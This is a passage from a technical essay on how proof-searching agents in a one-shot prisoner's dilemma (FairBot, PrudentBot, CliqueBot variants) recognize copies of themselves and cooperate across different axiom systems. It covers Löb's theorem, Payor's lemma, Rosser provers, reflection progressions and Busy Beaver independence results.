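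Lengyel also shows that T may prove that two programs agree on each number, yet fail to prove that a larger program behaves the same with either one. Let g be a program that searches for a T-proof of 0 = 1 and returns its code number. If f receives its input from g, PA proves that the combination never returns anything, because f runs forever on any number that g could return. If f is replaced with a program that returns its input, the combination still never returns anything, but T can't prove this, since that would again mean proving T's consistency. So T does not prove that the two combinations behave alike. Papers by Franco Montagna (1989) and by Robert Di Paola and Montagna (1991) had assumed that such replacements were always safe. Lengyel proves that, for a consistent T containing PA, they are safe only if T proves every true Π⁰₁ statement, which is impossible if a program can list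 T's theorems.

T can therefore prove that A and B agree when x is a definite number. If another program supplies x, T may first have to prove what that program returns. T can always prove this for an ordinary program that halts, but not always for one with an oracle.

### One game or a whole policy

Suppose A is the version of Slepnev's agent that takes an input, and the world program for the twin game calls A(x) and B(x) with the same fixed number x. T proves A(x) = B(x), so A finds the same two moral arguments as before and cooperates, and so does B. A benefits from its connection to B even though T does not prove that B is a copy. The same holds for any finite number of games with fixed inputs, because T can prove the equality for each game and combine the proofs.

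The missing proof matters if an agent judges its opponent's whole policy, meaning what the opponent does on every possible input. Let P be a more tolerant version of CliqueBot. P receives its opponent's source code and searches, up to some large fixed number of steps, for a T-proof that the opponent is equivalent to P. It cooperates if and only if it finds one. P therefore cooperates with exact copies of itself and with rewritten versions whose equivalence to P has a short enough proof. Now construct B from P in the same way as from A.

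When P plays against B, it finds no proof of equivalence, so it defects. B receives P's text and does what P would do with that input, which is to cooperate. P gets 3 and B gets 0, although the two programs are equivalent. If two programs with B's text play each other, both do what P does against B, so both defect and get 1.

FairBot avoids this because it only looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, which concerns a single input. Suppose FairBot uses PA and has an oracle, and construct B from FairBot. PA can prove the result of the test in B, so it proves that B treats FairBot as FairBot treats itself. Barasz and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with itself. PA therefore proves that B cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates too, and each gets 2.

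## Can stronger axioms reveal the copies that weaker ones miss?

If the self-referential copy B searches for proofs in PA, only agents with fairly weak axioms fail to recognize it. Its equivalence to A follows from the consistency of PA, which ZFC proves. An agent that misses a copy might therefore need stronger axioms. Two simpler copies, neither of which refers to itself, show how much an agent gains from stronger axioms.

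As before, let A return C or D on every input, and suppose PA proves that it always does.

### A copy that looks for contradictions

```
def ConsistencyCopy(x):
    go through all PA-proofs with fewer than x symbols
    if one of them proves 0 = 1: return the action that A(x) does not return
    else: return A(x)
```

If PA is consistent, ConsistencyCopy's search never succeeds and the program always does what A does. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that ConsistencyCopy is equivalent to A. PA+1 proves the equivalence too, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

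PA cannot prove that ConsistencyCopy is equivalent to A. Suppose some PA-proof of 0 = 1 had 5,000 symbols. ConsistencyCopy would then act differently from A on the input 5,001. The same argument can be formalized in PA for proofs of any length, so PA proves that if ConsistencyCopy is equivalent to A, then PA is consistent. If PA also proved the equivalence, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

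The tolerant version of CliqueBot, P, cooperates only with programs that it can prove equivalent to itself. We can build ConsistencyCopy from P instead of A and have two programs with this text play the twin game. Each does what P would do against such an opponent. If P searches for proofs in PA, it finds no proof that the opponent is equivalent to P, so both programs defect and get 1. If P searches in ZFC, with a step limit high enough to find the proof, both cooperate and get 2.

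### A copy that runs a Goodstein sequence

To prove that the second program is a copy, the agent needs an axiom stronger than the consistency of PA. That program uses a sequence of numbers that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. A number in hereditary base 2 is a sum of powers of 2 whose exponents are also written as sums of powers of 2, and so on. For example, 19 is 2^(2^2) + 2 + 1. A Goodstein sequence starts with any number in this form. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is then written in hereditary base 3, and the process repeats with the base increasing by 1 at each step.

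Starting from 3, the calculation is short:

| Term | In the current base | After raising the base | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 (less than the base 4) | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and grows for an extremely long time. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

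Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite, and replaces the base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal. The terms 4, 26 and 41 become ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. These ordinals get smaller at every step, even when the numbers grow. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must end, and it can only end at 0.

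ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not. The ordinals in the proof can be anything below a certain ordinal called ε₀. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, describes an earlier result by Gerhard Gentzen, that PA is consistent if there is no infinite descent below ε₀. Goodstein's theorem also implies the consistency of PA, and PA can prove this implication, so it cannot prove the theorem. The copy is now easy to write:

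```
def GoodsteinCopy(x):
    compute the Goodstein sequence that starts at x until it reaches 0
    return A(x)
```

If some Goodstein sequence never reached 0, GoodsteinCopy would run forever on that input and take no action. It is therefore equivalent to A if and only if Goodstein's theorem is true, which means ZFC proves the equivalence and PA does not. GoodsteinCopy would be useless as a player, because on input 4 it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

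PA+1 recognizes ConsistencyCopy but not GoodsteinCopy. Kirby and Paris's work implies that computing Goodstein sequences until they reach 0 takes longer than running any program that PA proves always halts. If PA+1 proved that GoodsteinCopy always halts, PA would prove the same of a program that runs GoodsteinCopy while searching for a contradiction in PA, and stops as soon as either task ends. This is because either PA is consistent and GoodsteinCopy halts, or the search finds a contradiction. But the search never succeeds, so the program takes at least as long as GoodsteinCopy, which is too long for a program that PA proves always halts.

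The same argument works for any true axiom of the form "this search never succeeds." An agent that starts from PA could not recognize GoodsteinCopy no matter how many consistency axioms it added.

### How small a test can defeat ZFC?

If ZFC is consistent and ConsistencyCopy searches ZFC-proofs instead of PA-proofs, an agent that reasons in ZFC cannot prove that ConsistencyCopy is a copy, by the same argument as for PA. The test can be small. Instead of spelling out the search, the program can run a suitable Turing machine for x steps and switch to the other action if the machine has halted. A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table with an entry for each of its internal states, and the number of states is a measure of its size.

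A suitable machine goes through all the proofs of ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. As Riebel (2023), in *The Undecidability of BB(748)*, explains, ZFC cannot prove that such a machine runs forever, since this would amount to proving its own consistency. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit machine whose behavior ZFC cannot settle. It had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records since then:

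| Date | Discoverer | States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | 7,910 |
| May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 1,919, then 748 |
| 2023 | Johannes Riebel | 745 |
| July and August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | 643, then 636 |
| July and August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | 588, then 549, then 432 |
| 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | 335 |
| 13 October 2026 | Mira | 254 |
| 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | 230 |
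| 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | 215 |

The first machine relied on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who had not published his proof that ZFC cannot settle it, rather than searching directly for a contradiction in ZFC. O'Rear's machines and their successors do test for a contradiction, but they use fewer axioms than ZFC has. O'Rear's, Riebel's and Wade's machines leave out the axioms of choice and regularity. Ligocki and House explain that these machines still halt exactly if ZFC is inconsistent, because any proof of a contradiction in ZFC can be translated into one that uses only the remaining axioms. Glazer's machine uses a theory that is consistent exactly if ZFC is. According to theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, this theory seems to have just one axiom schema (a pattern that generates infinitely many axioms).

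Ligocki cautioned that the machines down to 432 states could contain minor bugs, because nobody had formally verified them. The machines with 254, 230 and 215 states have proofs in the proof checker Rocq, which their discoverers or collaborators wrote with the help of AI models.

Whether a machine halts may also be undecidable in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, for much smaller machines. ZF can settle whether any machine with five or fewer states halts when started on a blank tape. Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot settle this for some machine with 20 states, and that PA cannot settle it for some machine with 10.

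A still smaller machine separates PA from ZFC. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine, found in November 2026, that halts exactly if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. The accompanying proof shows that New Foundations is equal in strength to systems that ZFC proves consistent. ZFC therefore proves that the machine runs forever, but PA does not, because New Foundations contains enough arithmetic for its consistency to imply that of PA. A test built from this machine could fool an agent that uses PA, but not one that uses ZFC.

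### Adding axioms about the agent's own theory

An agent that uses ZFC and misses a copy could add the axiom that ZFC is consistent. The lecture-note chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* calls the result ZFC⁺. If ZFC is sound, so is ZFC⁺, but ZFC⁺ does not prove its own consistency, so the agent now misses a ConsistencyCopy that searches ZFC⁺-proofs. Adding the consistency of ZFC⁺ gives ZFC⁺⁺, which has the same limitation. Even the theory that combines all the finite stages can't prove its own consistency.

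The agent could instead assume that T is sound. No single sentence of arithmetic expresses this, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth in arithmetic. Logicians therefore use infinitely many axioms, called reflection principles. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) summarizes them as the claim that whatever T proves is true.

Local reflection adds the axiom □s → s for every statement s, where □ stands for provability in T. When s is 0 = 1, this axiom is equivalent to the consistency of T. Local reflection over PA still does not reveal GoodsteinCopy. If PA proves s, the axiom □s → s adds nothing to PA. If PA does not prove s, the axiom follows from the true statement that a search for a proof of s never succeeds. Adding true statements of that kind to PA is not enough to reveal GoodsteinCopy.

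For every property φ of numbers, uniform reflection over a theory T adds the axiom that, for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. This lets the agent combine separate proofs for each n into a proof for all n, even where T cannot. For example, PA proves "GoodsteinCopy(n) = A(n)" for each particular n, and also proves that such a proof exists for every n. Adding uniform reflection to PA therefore gives a proof that the equality holds for all n.

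One round of uniform reflection over PA reveals ConsistencyCopy in the same way. For any n, either the search finds nothing, which PA can verify, or it finds a contradiction, in which case PA proves everything, including the equality. But it does not reveal the copy that searches ZFC-proofs. ZFC proves everything about numbers that PA with uniform reflection proves, so if PA with uniform reflection proved that ZFC is consistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency.

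### The progressions of Turing and Feferman

In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if one keeps adding such axioms. The progression starts with PA, and each finite stage after that adds an axiom stating that the previous stage is consistent. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, stage ω+1 adds the consistency of stage ω, and the process continues along the ordinals. Turing proved that for every true Π⁰₁ statement, some version of this progression proves it by stage ω+1. The equivalence of two programs that always halt is a Π⁰₁ statement, so the theorem seems to offer a way to recognize every copy of A that always halts.

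It doesn't, because of the words "a version". To write down the statement that a theory is consistent, one needs a program that lists the theory's axioms, and many different programs list the same axioms. Let Z be an always-halting program that may or may not be a copy of A, and consider this list:

```
def axioms(n):
    if A and Z disagree on some input below n: return "0 = 1"
    else: return the nth axiom of PA
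```

PA proves that if A and Z ever disagree, the theory listed by axioms() is inconsistent. So an agent that adds an axiom stating that the listed theory is consistent can prove that Z is equivalent to A. If Z is a copy, the list contains exactly the axioms of PA, and the new axiom is true.

But trusting PA justifies accepting this axiom only if the agent knows that the program lists PA's axioms, which requires knowing that A and Z never disagree. If PA does not prove Z equivalent to A, it also does not prove axioms() equivalent to the ordinary program that lists PA's axioms. If Z is an impostor, the new axiom is false, and adopting it makes the agent accept Z as a copy. An agent that tried every such list would accept every impostor.

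Turing's proof uses a more elaborate form of this trick. Walsh explains that the consistency axioms don't contribute to the result, because the truth of the statement is encoded in a non-standard description of PA, which becomes available at stage ω+1. Turing saw this problem and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". One could prove Fermat's Last Theorem this way, if it is true, but only by choosing a description that assumes it is true.

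Turing also considered progressions with local reflection and conjectured that they could prove every true statement of arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) recounts how Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. GoodsteinCopy shows why the conjecture fails. Local reflection adds only consequences of true statements that some search never succeeds, so repeating it, however often, never lets PA prove Goodstein's theorem. Feferman then proved that every true statement of arithmetic does have a proof in some progression with uniform reflection.

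Pakhomov and colleagues also showed that a progression along an ordering of type ω+1 is enough to prove any true equivalence between two programs, including programs that may run forever on some inputs. Orderings of type ω or shorter are not always enough.

They interpret the existence of such a bound as a negative result, because it means that the number of rounds of reflection a statement requires doesn't measure how hard the statement is. A suitable description of the ordering can make a very hard statement provable early. One of their proofs turns any statement of arithmetic into an ordering that has no infinite descent if and only if the statement is true. To know that reflection along this ordering is safe, one must know that it has no infinite descent, and therefore that the statement is true.

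No single progression proves every true equivalence. If a program generates the progression, it can also list all the progression's theorems, and any program that lists only true equivalences leaves some out.

### What would justify a stronger theory?

An agent's present theory T cannot prove that it would remain consistent if the new axiom, "T is consistent", were added. If it could, it would also prove its own consistency.

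Some axioms come with a weaker guarantee. A very weak theory proves that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so adding the axiom of choice to ZF creates no new risk of inconsistency. But according to BusyBeaverWiki, ZFC proves that a machine runs forever only if ZF also proves it, so adding the axiom reveals no further copies among programs that always halt.

T cannot prove even that adding the axiom "T is consistent" would preserve its consistency. If it could, the extended theory would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. But PA does prove that adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" would preserve its consistency. An agent that added only axioms with this guarantee could therefore add "PA is inconsistent" but not "PA is consistent". With the false axiom, it would prove that ConsistencyCopy differs from A on some input.

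The agent thus needs a reason that does not come from a proof in T. Kurt Gödel gave one in a 1951 lecture, where he argued that someone who sees that a system's axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and so knows something the axioms do not prove. An agent that accepts T as true, rather than just acting on its theorems, has the same reason to accept T's consistency and the reflection principles. Slepnev's agent only acts on theorems, so its designer would have to add a rule for extending T, and would have to trust T to justify that rule.

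The rule must also start from the right description of T, since a doctored list like axioms() could bring in a false statement. A natural choice is the program the agent already uses to list its axioms. Walsh points out that nobody has a precise definition of a natural description, which makes it hard to turn this into a general test.

Set theorists also have to choose axioms that their present theory cannot certify. Penelope Maddy proposes that they prefer theories that can interpret as many others as possible. This advice fails for some artificial statements, because adding either the statement or its negation lets the theory interpret more, and one cannot add both. The theories that mathematicians study have not produced such conflicts. Walsh reports that these theories fall into a single order of strength, and quotes John Steel's observation that natural ways of moving up this order never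 diverge in what they imply about the natural numbers. If this pattern holds, agents that adopt different well-known theories will not reach opposite conclusions about whether two programs are equivalent, though one may prove an equivalence that the other misses. The pattern comes from experience with existing theories, and nobody has proved that it must continue.

Sometimes the agent would need to know only one number. Let BB(215) be the largest number of steps that any 215-state machine runs on a blank tape before halting. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that PA, given the true value of such a number as an axiom, proves the corresponding theory consistent. With the true value of BB(215), PA could prove that ZFC is consistent, because it could prove that Reshetnikov's machine has not halted after that many steps. But the agent might be unable to tell if the number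 it was given was too small.

Even a sound rule for adopting stronger axioms leaves some copies unrecognized. If the agent follows a fixed rule, such as adding uniform reflection for its current theory every day, one program can list everything the agent will ever prove. These theorems together form a theory, and the agent will never recognize a ConsistencyCopy that searches that theory for contradictions. Recognizing it would require an axiom that the rule never supplies.

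## Can agents that reason from different axioms cooperate without proving that they are the same?

An agent that searches for proofs fails to identify some of its copies, however strong its axioms are. It may still cooperate with them, because in a single game only the opponent's action in that game matters. In 2010 Slepnev posed a puzzle on LessWrong about two such agents, programs A and B. Program A searches for a proof that A and B take the same action. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Program B does the same, but may search in a different proof system. The puzzle is to determine what the two programs do.

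Slepnev's programs stopped searching at some enormous proof length. Programs with a halting oracle have no such limit. If both use the same theory T, they search for a T-proof of the same statement, so T proves from their texts that they act alike. Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. This argument doesn't apply if A uses PA and B uses ZFC, because some statements are provable in ZFC but not in PA.

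The puzzle makes a program out of the informal strategy "cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do." Taken literally, it has no consistent answer against a program that always defects, since defecting would make the two players alike and so require cooperation. Slepnev's version does have an answer. If T proved that A acts like the defector, A would cooperate, T would prove that too, and T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove that the two act alike, and without that proof A defects, exactly as its opponent does.

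### Two FairBots

FairBot does not ask whether the two players act alike. It asks only what the opponent does:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA ⊢ "opponent cooperates with FairBot": return C
    else: return D
```

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays itself, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Simulating the opponent would not help, since each simulation would have to start another one.

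Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let s be the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself. PA proves □s → s from FairBot's text, so PA proves s. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. They also prove it for two FairBots written separately, without using the fact that the players act alike. Call the programs F and G, and let f be the statement "F cooperates with G" and g the statement "G cooperates with F". PA proves each of these lines:

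1. □f → g and □g → f. This restates the two programs. G cooperates if PA proves that F does, and F cooperates if PA proves that G does.
2. (□f ∧ □g) → (f ∧ g). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(f ∧ g) → (□f ∧ □g). Anyone with a proof that both programs cooperate can derive a proof for each.
4. □(f ∧ g) → (f ∧ g). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. f ∧ g. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

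PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the proof about the other, and each gets 2.

FairBots cooperate with each other because each needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Two programs that each defect exactly when they can prove that their opponent defects against them will defect against each other, by the same five-line proof with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

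None of the five lines states that F and G are equivalent, or even that they act alike. PA can prove that they act alike, but only after proving what each of them does. For Slepnev's payoff-comparing agent, T had to prove first that the twins act alike, and the chicken rule kept T from proving which action they take. FairBot has no chicken rule, so PA can prove its action outright.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) write that earlier constructions required the two players to be identical or nearly so. Critch (2016) calls tests for program equality fragile and extends the Löbian method to agents with limited resources.

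### PA against ZFC

Now suppose F searches for proofs in PA and G searches for proofs in ZFC. F cooperates if PA proves that G cooperates, and G cooperates if ZFC proves that F cooperates. The program texts therefore still imply □g → f, but they imply □ᶻf → g instead of □f → g, where □ᶻs means that s has a proof in ZFC.

The missing half of line 1 follows because PA proves □f → □ᶻf. A simple program translates any PA-proof into a ZFC-proof by replacing each axiom of PA with its derivation in set theory. PA proves that this translation always works, and therefore that ZFC proves whatever PA proves. Combining □f → □ᶻf with □ᶻf → g gives □f → g. The other four lines need no change, so PA proves f ∧ g. ZFC proves it too, so both programs find the proofs they search for and cooperate.

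F needs to establish only that a proof in ZFC would make G cooperate, which follows from G's text. The argument doesn't use the extra strength of ZFC or require PA to prove that ZFC is sound or consistent, which PA cannot do.

Slepnev's puzzle has a similar solution. Let A use PA and B use ZFC, and let e be the statement that A and B act alike. If PA proves e, ZFC proves it too, so both programs cooperate and e is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □e → e. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves e, so both programs cooperate.

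### What the theories must have in common

Barasz and colleagues state a general condition under which FairBots with different theories cooperate. There must be a theory S, a shared core, with these properties:

- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- Every theorem of S is a theorem of both players' theories.
- S proves that this is so.

For PA and ZFC, the core is PA. Two agents' theories may even contradict each other outside the core. In one example from Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot that uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" plays against a FairBot that uses PA+1. Both theories contain PA, and PA can prove this. The proof of mutual cooperation uses only PA, so both programs find it, even though no consistent theory contains both sets of axioms.

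The programs agree in this match, but that does not make them copies. Suppose the opponent uses a halting oracle to check whether PA is consistent, and cooperates if and only if it is. ZFC proves that this opponent cooperates, so the ZFC FairBot cooperates with it. PA does not prove this, so the PA FairBot defects. Another opponent could cooperate if and only if PA is *inconsistent*, so it always defects. The table shows what three FairBots do.

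| Opponent | FairBot using PA | FairBot using ZFC | FairBot using PA and "PA is inconsistent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of the other two FairBots | C | C | C |
| Always cooperates | C | C | C |
| Always defects | D | D | D |
| Cooperates exactly if PA is consistent | D | C | D |
| Cooperates exactly if PA is inconsistent | D | D | C |

In the bottom right corner, the FairBot with the false axiom cooperates with a defector and gets 0. Its unsound theory does no harm against other FairBots, but this opponent can exploit it.

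No two of the three programs are equivalent, so the tolerant CliqueBot's test for provable equivalence would reject every pair. The FairBots still cooperate, because each needs a proof about only one of its opponent's actions.

### Agents that must also prove a defection

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

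PrudentBot itself passes the test only because the second search uses PA+1. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that PA has no such proof, but PA can't. If both searches used PA, two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

For agents like this, a shared core is no longer enough for cooperation. Suppose the original PrudentBot meets a version that uses ZFC for the search about its own match, and ZFC plus the consistency of ZFC for the search about DefectBot. The ZFC version defects against DefectBot only if ZFC is consistent, and PA+1 does not prove that it is. The original therefore cannot prove that the ZFC version defects against DefectBot, so it defects. The ZFC version then has no proof that the original cooperates, so it defects as well, and both get 1. They would cooperate if the original also used ZFC plus the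 consistency of ZFC for its second search. Barasz and colleagues note that using a stronger theory for this search lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it any less safe.

*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent that avoids hypothetical matches against DefectBot. The agent uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S. If W proves that the opponent cooperates, the agent defects, on the grounds that such an opponent is too easy to predict. If only S proves it, the agent cooperates. A reader pointed out that the agent cooperates with a FairBot only if the FairBot's theory proves that W is consistent. The FairBot must prove that the agent cooperates, which requires proving that W does not prove the FairBot's cooperation, and a theory that fails to prove any statement is consistent. If W is PA and the FairBot also uses PA, both defect, because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

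### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a lemma that gives cooperation without Löb's theorem. In the form that Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains, it states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof takes six lines, each of which is a theorem of PA:

1. x → (□x → x). This is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x). PA proves line 1, so from any proof of x one can obtain a proof of □x → x.
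3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to groups whose members may each use a different extension of PA. Let E be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let □\*s mean that every member's theory proves s. A member cooperates if its theory proves □\*E → E, which means that if every member can prove that all will cooperate, then all will. If every member's theory proves □\*E → E, everyone cooperates, so PA proves □\*(□\*E → E) → E. The lemma also holds for □\*, so PA proves E.

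Here the shared core is part of the definition, because □\* covers exactly what the members' theories have in common. If each theory adds only finitely many axioms to PA, the common part is itself a theory that can be written as PA plus one axiom, namely that all the added axioms of at least one member are true. Critch counts about six lines of proof for this route and about eighteen for an argument that proves Löb's theorem along the way. With three or more FairBot-like players who each look for proofs about the others, the reasoning also becomes more deeply nested.

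*Comparing Payor & Löb* describes the difference in terms of belief and trust. A theory believes x if it proves x, and trusts itself about x if it proves □x → x. By Löb's theorem, a theory that trusts itself about x also believes x. By Payor's lemma, a theory believes x if it proves that trusting itself about x implies x.

One reader of Critch's post worried that a member would also cooperate if it could prove that □\*E is false, since □\*E → E would then be trivially true. This can't happen if all members use the same consistent theory, because such a theory can't prove that any statement is unprovable in it.

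When the theories differ, an agent can cooperate with a defector. Suppose a group consists of one such agent using ZFC and a second program, nominally assigned to PA, that always defects. PA proves that E is false, so PA could prove E only if it were inconsistent. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that □\*E is false, and therefore that □\*E → E. The ZFC agent then cooperates and gets 0. It would be safe if it considered only proofs in its own theory and cooperated when ZFC proves □ᶻE → E. But by Löb's theorem, ZFC proves this only if it proves E, so the agent would behave like FairBot.

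### A prover that skips some proofs

So far, differences in axioms have mattered less than one might expect. But two FairBots can fail to cooperate even if their provers accept exactly the same statements, when PA can't prove that they do.

The standard example goes back to J. Barkley Rosser, who used it in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A Rosser prover goes through all PA-proofs in a fixed order. It accepts a statement s if it finds a proof of s before any proof of ¬s. The notation □ᴿs means "the Rosser prover accepts s".

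If PA is consistent, no theorem has a refutation, so the Rosser prover never skips anything and accepts exactly the theorems of PA. In that case, however, PA cannot prove that the prover accepts every theorem. Somewhere in the list is a proof that 0 ≠ 1, and checking the finitely many proofs before it shows that none proves 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore come later, where the Rosser prover would ignore it. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1). If PA also proved that the Rosser prover accepts every theorem of PA, it would prove that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, and hence that PA is consistent.

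If F and G both use Rosser provers, lines 1 and 2 still hold, because they only restate the programs. Line 3 becomes □ᴿ(f ∧ g) → (□ᴿf ∧ □ᴿg), which may fail. PA can't prove that it is consistent. If it were inconsistent, every statement would have both a proof and a refutation, and the Rosser prover would accept only the statements whose proof came first. It might find a proof of f ∧ g before any refutation of it, but a refutation of f before any proof of f.

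With a suitable order of proofs, line 3 holds, and so does line 4. Line 5 fails for every Rosser prover, because Löb's theorem does not hold for □ᴿ. PA proves that □ᴿ(0 = 1) is false, so it proves □ᴿ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem held for □ᴿ, PA would therefore prove 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses two properties that PA can prove its ordinary prover has. First, if s → t and s have proofs, then t has a proof. Second, if s has a proof, then □s has one. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) uses Löb's theorem to show that no Rosser prover provably has both. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna constructed Rosser provers with the first property, as did Toshiyasu Arai, who also constructed others with the second. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found some with neither. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) mentions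 a Rosser prover that has the second property and satisfies line 3, so only the last step of the FairBot argument fails for it.

Every theorem of PA is still a theorem of both players' theories, as the shared core requires, but PA does not prove this. PA+1 does, because it proves that no theorem of PA has a refutation. But PA+1 cannot serve as the core, since the Rosser provers do not accept all of its theorems.

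Using Payor's lemma with a Rosser prover does not solve the problem, because the resulting agents also cooperate with DefectBot. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma's proof needs only two things: if s has a proof then so does □s, and if s → t and s have proofs then so does t. Bernardi and Montagna's Rosser provers meet both requirements, so two agents that cooperate when their Rosser prover accepts □ᴿE → E cooperate with each other. In a match with DefectBot, however, PA refutes E. When PA refutes a statement, such as 0 = 1, it can also prove that a Rosser prover does not accept that statement. PA therefore proves ¬□ᴿE, which makes □ᴿE → E trivially provable, so the agent cooperates and DefectBot gets 3. The ordinary prover avoids this because PA cannot prove that it does not accept a given false statement.

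### What do Rosser FairBots do?

The failure of the Löbian proof does not settle what two Rosser FairBots do. If PA proves that F cooperates, G's prover accepts the proof and PA can verify that it does, so PA also proves that G cooperates. If PA proves that F defects, it likewise proves that G defects. If PA cannot prove what either program does, both defect, because neither prover accepts a proof of cooperation. All three cases are consistent with the programs' general description.

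The statement that FairBot cooperates with itself is a Henkin sentence, one that expresses its own provability. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether such a sentence is provable, and Georg Kreisel answered in 1953 that it depends on how one expresses provability. Halbach and Visser recount in *The Henkin Sentence* that Kreisel accepted a formula as expressing provability if PA proves it of exactly PA's own theorems. He constructed one such formula with a provable Henkin sentence and another with a refutable one. Henkin suggested simpler examples, which translate easily into FairBots.

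A FairBot's prover could reject one particular statement, "this FairBot cooperates with itself", and accept everything else that PA proves. This FairBot defects against itself because its prover rejects the statement. PA can prove that it defects from the program's text, so if PA is consistent, the rejected statement is not a theorem and the prover accepts exactly what PA proves. If the prover instead accepts the statement without proof, the program cooperates with itself. PA then proves the statement, so the prover again accepts exactly the theorems of PA.

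Henkin objected that these formulas do not express provability. "Provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "provable", even if the same statements satisfy both. Kreisel had left the question open for the ordinary formula, as Löb observed in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin*, and Löb's theorem later settled it. An agent that reads its opponent's source code may still meet a prover with such an exception, whether or not Henkin would have counted it as a prover.

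Rosser's construction is less contrived than Kreisel's. Kurahashi (2014), in *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles*, studied sentences that PA proves equivalent to their own acceptance by a Rosser prover. Every statement that PA proves or refutes is one of these. If PA proves s, it proves □ᴿs, and if it refutes s, it refutes □ᴿs, so s and □ᴿs are provably equivalent. By contrast, only theorems are provably equivalent to their own ordinary provability.

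The order in which the prover goes through the proofs determines whether there are also undecidable sentences of this kind. Kurahashi showed that for some orders, PA proves or refutes every such sentence. With such a prover, PA always proves either that a Rosser FairBot cooperates with itself or that it defects. For other orders, PA neither proves nor refutes some of these sentences. *Henkin sentences and local reflection principles for Rosser provability* characterizes which sentences can arise in this way for some Rosser prover.

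The order of proofs also affects whether PA can prove that two agents act alike. Two people might independently write programs that each cooperate exactly when the program's prover does *not* accept the statement that the program cooperates. If both programs use the ordinary prover for PA, PA proves that each cooperates if and only if PA is consistent, and therefore that they act alike, but it does not prove how either acts.

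With a Rosser prover, both programs still cooperate, since *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) shows that sentences of this form are true whenever the theory is consistent. But PA may no longer be able to prove that the programs act alike. According to *Extensional Independence* (2025), Guaspari and Solovay proved in 1979 that whether all such sentences are provably equivalent depends on how one constructs the Rosser prover. So two programs can use the same prover and take the same action for the same reason, but whether PA can prove that they act alike depends on the order of the list.

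An agent that knows only which statements a prover accepts can therefore infer very little. Kurahashi's *The provability logic of all provability predicates* shows that, apart from ordinary propositional logic, only one general law holds for every formula that picks out a theory's theorems: if s has a proof, so does □s. This law is not enough to justify even line 3 of the FairBot argument.

### Unusual lists of axioms

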